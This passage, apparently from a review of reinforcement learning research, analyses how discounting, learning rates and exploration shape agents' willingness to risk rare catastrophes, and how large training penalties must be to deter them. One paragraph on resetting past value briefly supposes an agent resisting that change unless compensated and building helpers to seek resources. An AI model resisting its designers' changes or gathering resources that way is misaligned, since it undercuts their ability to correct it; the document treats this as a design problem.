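The result changes when losses are random. Suppose the agent loses 50 with probability p at each step, independently, and otherwise gains 1. Over an endless run, loss streaks of every finite length occur again and again. A long enough streak brings the score arbitrarily close to −50/(1 − γ), which is −500 at γ = 0.9. The lower limit is therefore −500 for any p above zero, so a one-in-a-billion chance of the worst outcome lowers it as much as a one-in-a-hundred chance.

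An agent that maximises this limit would accept a certain loss of 49 at every step, for a score of −490, to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance per step of losing 50. The limit also depends on runs of losses too rare for anyone to see. It takes 38 losses in a row to bring the score from 10 to within 10 points of −500, and at p = 0.01 the chance of that on any one attempt is 10⁻⁷⁶.

A disaster that happens once and has no lasting effects does not change the same agent's score. Dohmen and Trivedi prove that the rewards in any finite opening part of a run leave the lower limit unchanged, because their total weight is multiplied by γ at every later step. At γ = 0.99, a loss of a million counts for less than 1 after 1,375 steps. If poisoning a river once would raise the agent's steady reward from 1 to 1.01 per step, the agent would do it however large the one-off penalty. One-off losses don't affect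 the long-run average reward either. A catastrophe that ends all later reward lowers both scores, but only by the steady reward the agent loses.

Maximising a fading score can also require unlimited memory. Dohmen and Trivedi prove this with a player who tries to lower the score's low point; with all signs reversed, their example describes an agent that tries to raise the high point. One action gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2, followed by −4 at the next step. With γ = 0.5, repeating only the first action gives a score of 2, and repeating only the second gives a high point of 0. The agent does better if it repeats the first action for a while, takes the second once, and then returns to the first until its score recovers. With three 1s before each 2, the high point is 2.71. It approaches 3 only if the runs of 1s keep getting longer, so the agent must remember how long the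 previous runs were.

Dohmen and Trivedi make the problem more manageable by counting only a fixed window of recent steps and ignoring any earlier losses. The agent then needs to remember only that window, although the number of states to compute can grow exponentially with its length.

### Adding up the fading scores

An agent can instead maximise the sum of its scores over time, so that each reward counts when it arrives and again, with less weight, at every later step. Dohmen and Trivedi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets*, use the example of a used-car dealer who wants a valuable stock of cars at all times while each car loses value. They point out that, intuitively, fast depreciation might push the dealer towards bolder purchases, but slow depreciation might too, because a dealer with a large stock can better withstand a failure.

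Depreciation does not change which policy is best. Let δ be the discount factor for the future and γ the factor by which past rewards fade. A reward r at step k contributes rδᵏ when it arrives, rδᵏ⁺¹γ one step later, rδᵏ⁺²γ² the step after that, and so on, for a sum of rδᵏ/(1 − γδ). The total is the ordinary discounted return multiplied by 1/(1 − γδ). This constant is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Averaging the scores over time gives a similar result, with the constant 1/(1 − γ).

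In their example, a car dealer chooses between two markets. One offers a 50 per cent chance per day of finding a car worth 5, and the other a 25 per cent chance per day of finding one worth 7. With δ = 0.5, waiting reduces the expected value of a single purchase to 3.3 in the first market and 2.8 in the second, so the dealer chooses the first. For a single purchase, the dealer switches to the second market when δ rises above 0.75, but changing γ never affects the choice.

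Letting past gains fade quickly and past losses slowly has the same effect as increasing the penalty for losses. The same calculation, applied to gains and losses separately, gives losses an extra weight of (1 − γ₁δ)/(1 − γ₂δ), where γ₁ applies to gains and γ₂ to losses. With δ = 0.99, γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.99, each loss counts 5.5 times as much relative to gains as it otherwise would. Unlike using two discount rates for the future, this creates no time inconsistency, but δ still reduces the weight of late losses.

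### Resetting the value of the past

Fading weights also avoid an odd consequence of exponential discounting. If an agent discounts by 10 per cent a year from a fixed starting date, rewards in year 66 count for less than a thousandth as much as rewards in year 0. If the agent also thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of travelling back to year 0 and using its resources there, then from year 66 on it would rather pursue that chance than do anything useful in the present. Nothing in the objective corrects this, because the agent's plans are consistent over time.

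One remedy is to reset the value of the past at regular intervals, either to zero or to weights that decrease with distance into the past, as they do with distance into the future. The designer would compensate the agent for any value it loses, so that it has no reason to resist. The agent could still build helpers that search for time travel and bring resources back to the present, but a cap on the value of any single moment would reduce that incentive.

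If no action can change the past, erasing the record of past rewards makes no difference to a risk-neutral agent, because its past reward is the same whatever it does next. But an agent whose caution depends on its accumulated reward will then act as if it were starting a new run. If earlier losses had made it careful, it may stop being careful.

### Old outcomes as evidence

An agent that estimates a gamble's value with a constant learning rate α gives less weight to older outcomes. At α = 0.1, the weighted average age of the outcomes is nine trials, the same as in a plain average of the last 19 outcomes. The last 20 outcomes carry 88 per cent of the weight.

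Suppose a gamble brings a gain of 1 with probability 0.99 and a loss of 200 with probability 0.01. It loses 1.01 on average, but 82 per cent of 20-trial windows contain no loss, since 0.99²⁰ = 0.82. After such a window, the agent estimates the gamble's value at close to 1 and prefers it to a safe action worth 0. When a loss comes, a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the estimate from 1 to −19.1. If the agent keeps observing the gamble, 29 gains in a row bring the estimate back above zero. In the long run, the estimate is positive after about 74 per cent of outcomes, so an agent with no preference for risk usually favours a losing gamble.

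*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (2016) describes a similar failure when outcomes come in long blocks. An action gives a positive reward for many trials, then a strongly negative one for equally many, and the cycle repeats forever. In each block, a learner whose step size does not shrink starts to value the action as if the current outcome were permanent. With a step size of α = 0.1, outcomes of 1 and −100, and blocks of 100 trials, its estimate ends every good block at 0.997. The paper instead considers a binary model, in which a policy either avoids aversive signals forever or does not.

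A plain average gives old outcomes the same weight as new ones, so it keeps the effect of early losses but adapts slowly if the environment changes. It can also start with a long run of trials without a loss. If the probability of a loss is p = 0.01, about half of all learners see none in their first 69 trials, and if p = 0.0001, about half see none in their first 6,900.

### Why low estimates persist

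So far the agent has observed the gamble's outcome whether or not it chose the gamble. Most agents see only the results of their own actions, and this changes the effect of a loss. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate stops choosing the gamble after its estimate falls to −19.1. It then sees no further outcomes, so the estimate stays there. Avoiding the gamble is correct here because it loses on average, but the agent would also have abandoned it if the loss had been 50 instead of 200, when the gamble would have been worth 0.49 on average.

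An agent that underestimates an action stops trying it, so it doesn't discover its mistake as it would if it had overestimated the action and kept trying it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect and offered it as an alternative to risk aversion in explaining caution.

This bias can arise even if the agent never stops sampling an action completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7 per cent of the time, even though the learner weights all draws equally. A first average of 1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after ten more draws,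 while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after one more. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation, so it is larger for noisier actions.

Denrell proves that the bias has the same direction for any payoff distribution whenever a better first impression leads to more draws. It also appears with a constant learning rate if the learner's initial estimate is correct. At α = 0.1, 90 per cent of an initial error remains after one further draw and 35 per cent after ten. Averaged over many learners, beliefs updated by Bayes' rule are correct. But if the payoffs and the prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most of these learners still end up with beliefs below that average, balanced by a minority with high beliefs.

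### A learner that comes to prefer the riskless action

Occasional exploration should, it seems, correct such errors. A standard algorithm called ε-greedy keeps the average payoff of each action. At step t, it picks a random action with probability εₜ and otherwise the action with the highest average. Haupt and Narayanan (2026), in *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand*, prove that this algorithm nevertheless chooses a riskless action with a probability that approaches 1, even when risky actions have the same expected payoff. The theorem has three conditions:

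- The riskless action pays a fixed amount, and no other action pays more on average.
- The payoffs of all other actions have continuous, symmetric distributions.
- The exploration rate εₜ falls to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite, as with εₜ = 1/t.

To see why, suppose there are two actions, the riskless one pays 0, and X is the sum of all payoffs from the risky one so far. While X is positive, the agent picks the risky action at almost every step, so X changes quickly and soon returns to zero. The chance that a symmetric random walk stays positive for n moves is about 1/√(πn), which is below 2 per cent after 1,000 moves. While X is negative, the agent picks the risky action only when it explores, with probability εₜ/2, so X rarely changes. X is therefore negative nearly all the time.

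In simulations for *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) found the same preference when payoffs came from an exponential distribution, which is not symmetric. When every reasonable action carried some risk, the agent still favoured the least variable one, but not exclusively. They also tested a risky action that was better on average. In the version they describe, it paid between −1 and 1.2, with an average of 0.1, while the safe action always paid 0. After 1,000 steps the algorithm still chose the safe action more than half the time, although it is certain to favour the better action eventually.

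Their first correction divides each payoff by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose the action. If the agent picks the risky action 5 per cent of the time when X is negative and 95 per cent when it is positive, the correction multiplies that action's payoffs by 4.5 in the first case and by 1.03 in the second. X then moves less often when it is negative but in larger steps, so its variance per time step is the same whether it is negative or positive, and it spends half its time in each state. The proof covers two actions with an average payoff of zero, one of them riskless, and requires exploration to fall more slowly than 1/√t. In simulations, the method failed when exploration fell as 1/t or when they added a third, worse action.

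Dividing by the probability itself is the usual way to get an unbiased estimate of an action's value, but it makes the agent favour risk. Payoffs received while X is negative would count 20 times as much, so X would stop being negative too quickly and the agent would spend most of its time preferring the risky action.

The second correction adds an optimism bonus of ρ√(log t / N) to the average of an action the agent has tried N times. Haupt and Narayanan prove that a large enough ρ restores risk neutrality among any number of actions with equal expected payoffs. In simulations, ρ = 2 was large enough but ρ = 0.02 was not. After 1,000 steps with ρ = 2, an action tried 10 times gets a bonus of 1.7, and one tried 990 times gets 0.2.

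Haupt and Narayanan want these corrections because a lender's algorithm might otherwise reject applicants whose credit histories are merely more variable. Sending the agent back to a risky action is less attractive when that action can cause a catastrophe. A bonus meant for ordinary payoffs would not send the agent back after such a loss, because nine gains of 1 and one loss of 200 average −19.1, which is too low for a bonus of 1.7 to offset. The bonus does, however, encourage the agent to try a dangerous action that has not yet caused a large loss.

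### Different learning rates for good and bad surprises

An agent can also learn faster from bad surprises than from good ones. Let α⁺ be the learning rate for outcomes above the current estimate and α⁻ the rate for outcomes below it. For the gamble from the first section, with a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 50, a small pair of rates brings the estimate z close to the point where the average upward and downward changes are equal:

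α⁺ × 0.99 × (1 − z) = α⁻ × 0.01 × (z + 50).

| α⁻/α⁺ | Estimated value of the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | −0.01 |
| 5 | −1.45 |

With equal learning rates, the agent learns the gamble's true average. If it learns twice as fast from bad surprises, it narrowly refuses the gamble in favour of a certain 0. It refuses whenever α⁻pL exceeds α⁺(1 − p)g, so in this comparison the ratio of the rates multiplies every loss by the same factor, however severe the loss is. A loss ten times as large and a tenth as likely therefore has almost the same effect. The agent also undervalues harmless noise. At a ratio of 2, it values a fair coin flip for 1 or −1 at −0.33 instead of 0.

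The two rates also determine how long a loss influences the agent. With both at 0.1, a loss of 50 lowers the estimate from 1 to −4.1, and 16 gains in a row make it positive again. With α⁻ = 0.2 and α⁺ = 0.05, the loss lowers it to −9.2 and recovery takes 46 gains. With the rates swapped, the agent returns to the gamble after five gains. Before the first loss, the choice of α⁻ makes no difference, because no outcome has been worse than the estimate.

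### When boldness or caution wins

Forgetting losses and missing them by luck make the agent bolder, while undersampling after a loss makes it more cautious. To compare them, take gambles that gain 1 or lose L and are worth exactly 0 on average, like the safe alternative. Let the agent use α = 0.1 for all surprises and explore on 10 per cent of steps, choosing each action half the time when it does. It then tries the gamble on 95 per cent of steps while it prefers it and on 5 per cent while it does not. If the estimate is positive after a share f of observed outcomes, the agent prefers the gamble for the following share of its time:

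(f/0.95) / (f/0.95 + (1 − f)/0.05).

| Chance of loss | Loss | Prefers the gamble if it sees every outcome | Prefers it if it sees only its own outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 80% | 17% |
| 0.001 | 999 | 96% | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 99% | 89% |

Undersampling has a larger effect than luck when losses are common, but a smaller one when they are rare. The agent almost always avoids the harmless coin flip but usually prefers the gamble in which it can lose 9,999. That is roughly the opposite of what a designer worried about catastrophes would want. Letting the agent observe the outcomes of options it did not choose makes it take more risks in every row.

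*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) reaches the same conclusions from a formal model. A risk-neutral learner may come to prefer a sure thing to a symmetric gamble of equal value, even if it learns optimally. When the gamble is negatively skewed, with rare but severe losses, the learner may seek risk instead. Information about forgone payoffs also increases risk-taking. People do not always become cautious either. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert found that the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk in changing environments.

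These shares assume that the agent survives its losses and keeps learning. With a one-in-10,000 chance of loss, it takes the gamble 10,000 times on average before its first loss gives it any reason to be careful. If that loss is a catastrophe that ends the run, the agent never reaches the cautious phase.

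## Simulated agents with non-exponential discounting

Most of the results above come from small problems with exact solutions. Simulations can test whether agents that search or learn behave the same way. Researchers have run such simulations with non-exponential discounting since at least 2017.

### Planning agents in 2017

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, compared three discount functions in an agent that already knew its environment. The agent planned, usually ten steps ahead, with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates each action's value by simulating many possible futures. At every step, it could take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move along a path that gave nothing until the sixth step, when it gave 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always took the small reward earned 792, and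 one that always followed the path earned 33,000.

With exponential discounting, the agent always took the small reward for γ up to 0.4 and always followed the path for γ of 0.6 and above. At 0.5 its choice varied, probably because of small errors in the search. It never departed from the plan it had made one step earlier.

With hyperbolic discounting, the agent procrastinated at one of the settings tested. At each of the 200 steps, it planned to take one more small reward and then follow the path, so it never started on the path and earned only 792. It kept its plans at all the other settings. An inconsistent discount function can therefore go unnoticed in tests unless the choices are close in value.

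The parameter values are doubtful, however. Lamont and colleagues report short-sighted behaviour at low k and far-sighted behaviour at high k, the opposite of what their formula implies. They observed procrastination at k = 1.8, but by the formula it should begin at about k = 8. At k = 10, starting at once is worth 1,000/51 = 19.6, which is less than the 4 + 1,000/61 = 20.4 from taking 4 first and starting one step later.

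The third function, power discounting, gives a reward on date t a weight of t^(−1.01). It is time-consistent, and the agent's horizon grows with age. The agent took small rewards for about 100 steps, then alternated, and finally followed the path every time, for a total of 15,412. Lamont and colleagues attribute the change to the growing horizon, but the weights do not explain why the agent took small rewards at first. At step 1, a reward on date 6 has 16 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, so the reward of 1,000 counts for 164, while six small rewards together count for about 10. The tree search or the code may be responsible for the early choices.

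Nothing in this environment is uncertain and no action brings a loss, so these tests measure patience and not risk-taking.

### Building a hyperbolic agent from exponential ones

Fedus and colleagues get around the Bellman equation's need for a single discount factor by writing the hyperbolic function as a weighted average of exponential ones:

∫₀¹ (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1) · γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + kt).

For k = 1, this is the plain average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1. The formula is the earlier average over unknown hazard rates, rewritten with γ = e^(−λ). For any fixed policy, the hyperbolic value of an action is therefore the same weighted average of its exponential values. One neural network can learn the exponential values for several discount factors at once, and the agent then adds them up.

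The identity holds only if all the values are for the same policy. If each value is estimated as though the agent will later act on that value's own discount factor, the sum mixes the values of different policies.

The network can also learn only a few discount factors, and the largest must stay below 1 to keep training stable. Moghimi and colleagues later reused this method with ten discount factors, k = 0.05 and an upper limit of 0.999. Their description of the weights is enough to calculate the discount function the agent actually uses.

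| Steps of delay | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hyperbolic weight, k = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Sum of ten exponentials | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.000000003 |

The sum drops by a third at the first step because one of the ten discount factors is zero. At long delays it falls far below the hyperbola, because every exponential with γ below 1 eventually decays faster than a hyperbola. At 1,000 steps the agent gives a loss a quarter of the weight it would have under hyperbolic discounting, though this is still about 110 times its weight under exponential discounting with γ = 0.99. At 10,000 steps the agent hardly counts the loss. The approximation therefore removes much of the slow decline that would make a hyperbolic agent careful about very late losses.

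The method works better over short delays. In the six-target grid, where every reward is at most 11 steps away, Moghimi and colleagues found that ten discount factors recovered the best target in all three hyperbolic cases, while three discount factors recovered it in only one.

### Pathworld and an unknown hazard

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice among paths. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end, so doubling the reward quadruples the length. The agent trains without danger, using hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05. In the test, each episode has its own hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent may die at any step before it reaches the reward.

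The true value of path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²), which the hyperbolic agent should learn. The table gives the mean squared error of the agents' estimates across the paths.

| Distribution of hazard rates in the test | Agent | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.002 |
| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 |
| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 |
| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 |
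| | Five agents with a single γ | 0.566 to 2.809 |
| Uniform, same mean | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.235 |
| | Exponential, γ = 0.975 | 0.266 |
| | Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 0.470 |
| | Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 4.029 |

Fedus and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting is more robust even when the agent's beliefs about the hazard are wrong, but the figures only partly support this. The best agent with a single γ had a smaller error than two of the three hyperbolic agents with the wrong k, and hyperbolic discounting had only a slight advantage over γ = 0.975 under uniform hazard rates.

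More accurate estimates also don't necessarily change the agent's choice. Paths 4 and 5 tie for best, each with a true value of 2.22, and the agent with γ = 0.975 picks one of them. Its estimates are wrong mainly in size. Its discounting gives path 4 a value of 2.67 instead of 2.22, and would give a tenth path 0.80 instead of 1.67.

An agent can die in Pathworld, but it then loses only the reward at the end of the path. The chance of dying is 44 per cent on path 4 and 56 per cent on path 5, and a hyperbolic agent values the two paths equally. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the hazard rate as a property of the environment, although it may depend on the policy.

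### Where the first Atari gains came from

They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong learning agent for Atari games. The hyperbolic version did better than the original in 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game, each using a different random seed.

Unlike the original, this version learned values for several discount factors and acted on their hyperbolic sum. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues trained another agent that learned all the values but acted on a single exponential one. It performed nearly as well, and the difference was not significant. The improvement therefore came mainly from learning values for several discount factors at once. Predicting rewards over different periods seems to help the network form a more useful description of the game, whichever prediction the agent acts on.

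The extra predictions did not work well with every part of Rainbow. In a smaller test, they helped a simpler agent, C51, in nine of ten games. But when the agent also used prioritised replay, which revisits the experiences with the largest prediction errors more often, results got worse in four of the ten. These comparisons do not show whether hyperbolic discounting made the agent more or less willing to take risks.

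### Why a hyperbolic plan needs a clock

Schultheis and colleagues object that this method's policy depends only on the current state. In the earlier choice between 1 now and 1.10 a step later, an agent with k = 1 plans to take the 1 if the offer comes immediately but to wait if it comes after step 9. If the state looks the same on both occasions, a policy that doesn't track time must choose the same action, so the agent cannot carry out its plan.

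In practice, the agent of Fedus and colleagues applies its original weights afresh at every step, so it is the naive agent described earlier. In a plain-language account, Moghimi and colleagues describe this as resetting "time zero" each time the agent acts.

The correction is to multiply the weight of each discount factor γᵢ by γᵢ^t at step t and rescale the weights to sum to 1. If the agent starts with equal weights on 0.5 and 0.9, for example, 99.5 per cent of the weight is on 0.9 after nine steps. The agent becomes more patient over time, as its first plan required.

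Schultheis and colleagues themselves use a different method, designed for continuous time. They give the value function V two inputs, the state x and the time t, and require that

h(t) · V(x, t) = max over actions of [reward rate + expected rate of change of V],

where h(t) = −d′(t)/d(t) is the hazard rate that corresponds to the discount function. With exponential discounting, h is constant and V does not depend on time. They use the generalised hyperbolic form d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)^a, for which h(t) = ak/(1 + kt). The exponent a must exceed 1, since otherwise a steady reward would have infinite value.

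A neural network represents V. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation at randomly chosen states and times. The method requires a known model of the environment and a finite set of actions.

In the first of two test problems, an agent can spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it at a randomly fluctuating interest rate. The process may end at any time. With hyperbolic discounting, the agent spends at first and later switches to investing, unless its account is already full. In the second problem, the agent moves along a line with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. The hyperbolic agent goes to the small reward, stays there for a while, then leaves for the large one. With exponential discounting, the values of the actions do not change over time in either problem, so the agent has no reason to switch.

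Schultheis and colleagues call these switches preference reversals, but the agent planned them from the start. To an observer, the agent would seem to become bolder over time, because investing yields a reward only if the process continues, but it is risk-neutral throughout. The only risk in either problem is that the rewards stop, so the tests do not measure how the agent would treat a separate loss.

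The paper also infers an agent's discount function from the times at which the agent switches actions. On simulated data, the estimates were close to the true parameters. However, the method assumes that the agent maximises expected discounted reward, so it would attribute a switch to discounting even if risk aversion that fades with time had caused it.

### Saving for an early or a late goal

Moghimi and colleagues varied both discounting and risk aversion in a wealth-management task. The agent starts with 100 and invests in one of 15 portfolios. The most cautious has an expected return of 5.3 per cent and a volatility of 3.7 per cent, while the most aggressive has an expected return of 8.9 per cent and a volatility of 19.5 per cent. The agent can buy an early goal for 100 halfway through and a late goal for 150 at the end. The early goal is worth a reward of 1,000, and the late goal is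 worth either 1,000 or 2,000.

When both goals were worth the same, the agents bought the early one whenever they could afford it. The table gives results for the 30-period version with a late goal worth 2,000, averaged over three training runs with 10,000 test episodes each. The risk-averse agents maximise CVaR over the worst tenth of cases.

| Agent | Discounting | Buys early goal | Buys late goal | Average undiscounted reward |
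|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | None | 23% | 74% | 1,702 |
| Risk-neutral | γ = 0.99 | 28% | 70% | 1,670 |
| Risk-neutral | k = 0.05 | 44% | 59% | 1,612 |
| Risk-averse | None | 89% | 6% | 1,014 |
| Risk-averse | k = 0.05 | 84% | 9% | 1,015 |

An agent that can already afford the early goal can either buy it safely or wait and gamble on the market. If it can reach only one goal, it should wait when its chance of reaching the late one exceeds 50 per cent without discounting, 58 per cent with exponential discounting at γ = 0.99, and 71 per cent with hyperbolic discounting at k = 0.05. The hyperbolic agent therefore buys the early goal more often and looks more risk-averse, although it is only more impatient.

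Explicit risk aversion had a much larger effect. Both CVaR agents chose the early goal in most episodes, and their rates differed by less than the standard error of either rate. Here the discount function had a clear effect only on the risk-neutral agents.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the hyperbolic shape. The only rewards come at periods 15 and 30, so only the ratio of their two weights matters to a risk-neutral agent. At k = 0.05 that ratio is 0.70, and an exponential agent with γ of about 0.977 has the same ratio and hence the same best plan. The hyperbolic shape has a distinct effect only when the delays change. In the 10-period version, the ratio is 0.83, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.964, so no single γ matches the hyperbolic agent in both versions.

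The task also has no catastrophic outcome. The worst result, missing both goals, gives a reward of zero, and a fall in wealth matters only if it puts a goal out of reach. Severe market crashes are even rarer than in real markets because the simulated returns follow a normal distribution.

### Fifty Atari games

Moghimi and colleagues also tested the corrected weights on 50 Atari games, with three random seeds per game and 40 million frames of training. The main baseline was the same hyperbolic agent with the fixed weights of Fedus and colleagues. All the agents were risk-neutral.

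| Baseline | Games in which the corrected agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, fixed weights | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Hyperbolic, fixed weights, with a clock | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Several horizons, acting on the largest γ | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The mean improvement over the main baseline was 39.9 per cent, more than twice the median, so a few games with large gains raised the average. When the baseline also received the time step as an input, the mean improvement fell to 15.7 per cent and the median to 8.0 per cent. More than half of the original gain may have come from the time-step input rather than from consistent discounting. The remaining gain is the best evidence in these experiments that time consistency helps an agent learn. Each game had only three seeds, so the results for individual games are uncertain.

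The comparisons with exponential agents are harder to interpret because neither of those agents had a clock. The agent that learned values for several horizons but acted on the largest γ beat the plain exponential agent in 30 games, by a median of 9.6 per cent. This agrees with the earlier finding that the extra predictions help by themselves.

Game scores are also a poor measure of risk-taking. The experiments clipped the rewards, which in the usual Atari set-up turns every reward into −1, 0 or 1. An agent trained this way receives the same penalty for losing 1,000 points as for losing one. Losing a life ended the episode during training, so the agent had a reason to survive. However, a higher score could come from staying alive longer or from scoring faster while taking more risks, and the results do not separate the two.

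### The missing experiment

None of these simulations varied the discount function while measuring how often agents caused rare, severe losses. Moghimi and colleagues describe a windy version of the lunar lander, a standard task in which a crash loses the agent 100 points, but they report no crash rates. Chen studied ruin, but only with exponential discounting and with gambles that failed often.

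The acceptance rule for delayed losses suggests a test in which an action brings a gain of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2,400 after 100 steps. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 should accept this gamble, and a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.01 should refuse it. Comparing fixed and corrected weights would also require a precaution that the agent can plan early but that reduces its reward later.

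Such an experiment would need far more data on losses than a comparison of scores does. To estimate an agent's loss rate to within about ten per cent, researchers would have to observe around 100 losses, which would take about 100,000 risky actions. They would also have to check whether each agent had experienced a loss in training, because after 1,000 risky actions 37 per cent of agents would not have, and those agents would take the gamble under any discount function.

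## Penalising catastrophes in training

A designer can cancel the discounting by multiplying a penalty by 1/d(D), but this requires knowing the delay D, and often the designer knows only the longest possible delay. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) shows how large the penalty must be in that case.

### The smallest penalty that rules out a mistake

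The designer first lists the unsafe states, such as those in which a robot has fallen over. Other states lead to an unsafe one whatever the agent does, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. Thomas and colleagues call these states irrecoverable, and assume that an unsafe state always follows within H steps. They treat unsafe states as absorbing, with a reward of −C at every step.

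At best, a mistake brings the highest possible reward, r_max, for H steps and −C for ever after. This is worth

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ).

At worst, an agent that stays safe gets the lowest ordinary reward, r_min, for ever, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The agent avoids the mistake if the first value is below the second, which requires

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The table uses rewards between 0 and 1. An agent that enters the unsafe state loses C at every step from then on, which has the same effect as a single loss of C/(1 − γ) on entry.

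| | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per step, γ = 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.7 | 23,000 |
| Equivalent single loss | 11 | 173 | 2.3 million |
| Penalty per step, γ = 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Equivalent single loss | 10 | 105 | 1,720 |

A small penalty is enough at H = 10 because the mistake also ends a stream of ordinary reward worth up to 100 at γ = 0.99. At H = 1,000, losing that stream hardly matters because the agent collects nearly all of its discounted value before the failure.

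At long delays, a much smaller penalty is enough under hyperbolic discounting. With k = 0.01 and 10,000 steps left, the same comparison gives a C of about 1.1 at H = 1,000. The hyperbolic agent's changing preferences do no harm in this case, because the penalty makes the mistake the worse option whenever the agent could make it. But the required penalty rises as the run nears its end, and with fewer than H steps left, the failure may come after the run ends and go unpenalised.

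The bound guarantees safety only for an agent that finds the best policy in a world without randomness, and only from states where a safe action exists. Thomas and colleagues extend it to an agent with an imperfect model of its environment. The model predicts a set of possible next states, which must include the real one, and the agent values each action by the worst of them. If some action is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ) by this estimate, the agent's choice is safe. Assuming the worst seemed to discourage exploration, so the algorithm they tested averages over several learned models instead, and the extended guarantee doesn't cover it.

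That agent controlled four simulated robots, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, and calculated C from the lowest and highest rewards it had seen. Over five training runs per method, it earned at least as much reward as several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations. It still committed some violations because it had to learn how the robots moved.

### When every action carries some risk

Thomas and colleagues also sketch a version for random environments. An action counts as safe if the agent can afterwards keep its chance of ever failing below p, and as dangerous otherwise. They assume that a dangerous action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. One of their conditions on the penalty is then

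C > [r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min]/(qγ^H − p),

which makes sense only if qγ^H exceeds p. But they also note that q cannot exceed p, so the condition never holds.

An example shows why no size of penalty works. Action A has a 0.9 per cent chance of immediate failure, and action B has a 1 per cent chance of failure after 100 steps. At γ = 0.99, discounting gives B's failure the same weight as a 0.37 per cent chance of immediate failure, so B looks safer than A. A larger penalty only increases the agent's preference for B, the more dangerous action. The agent ranks the two correctly only if γ is above about 0.99895.

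The argument can work if safe and dangerous actions differ clearly in risk. Suppose safe actions have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of ever leading to failure, and dangerous ones have at least a 1 per cent chance of failure within 100 steps. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of about 375 per step is enough. If failure can take 1,000 steps, no penalty is guaranteed to work, even if the dangerous action is certain to fail. If every step carries some unavoidable risk, every policy will almost surely fail eventually, so all actions count as dangerous and the distinction is useless.

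Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow randomness but drop discounting. In their tasks, every run ends in either a goal or an unsafe state. They look for the smallest penalty on an unsafe ending that makes the agent minimise its chance of one, whatever the other rewards are. Their answer is

(r_max − r_min) × N/κ,

or −r_min if that is larger. N is the longest expected length of a run under any policy that is sure to finish. κ measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending, and is the smallest difference in that chance between any two policies, taken at the state where the two differ most.

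The reasoning is similar to that behind the acceptance rule for delayed losses. Over a run of N steps, a riskier policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min) × N in reward, and it raises the probability of a catastrophe by at least κ. To offset the largest possible gain, the penalty must be (r_max − r_min) × N / κ. With rewards between 0 and 1, runs of 100 steps and a κ of 0.001, this is 100,000.

The paper's definition of κ should ignore pairs of equally safe policies. Taken literally, it makes κ zero whenever two policies are equally safe, which would make the penalty infinite in most tasks. The paper is also wrong to state that any penalty smaller than the formula's makes the best policy unsafe for all other rewards. The formula gives the penalty for the worst case, and a smaller one can be enough. For example, in a one-step task where the safe ending has a reward of 1, a reward of 0 for the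 unsafe ending is enough to deter the agent, although the formula gives −1.

Calculating N and κ requires knowledge of every policy, so the practical algorithm uses a rougher estimate. It sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far. This assumes κ is 1, as it would be without randomness. If outcomes are random, the penalty grows as catastrophes lower the agent's value estimates, so the agent has to experience some before the penalty is large enough.

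Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting hazards. Over ten training runs, the robot failed much less often than it did with three standard methods, two of which set an explicit limit of zero on safety costs, but its returns were lower. These results are empirical, because the proof does not cover the estimated penalty or the neural network.

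### The cost of an oversized penalty

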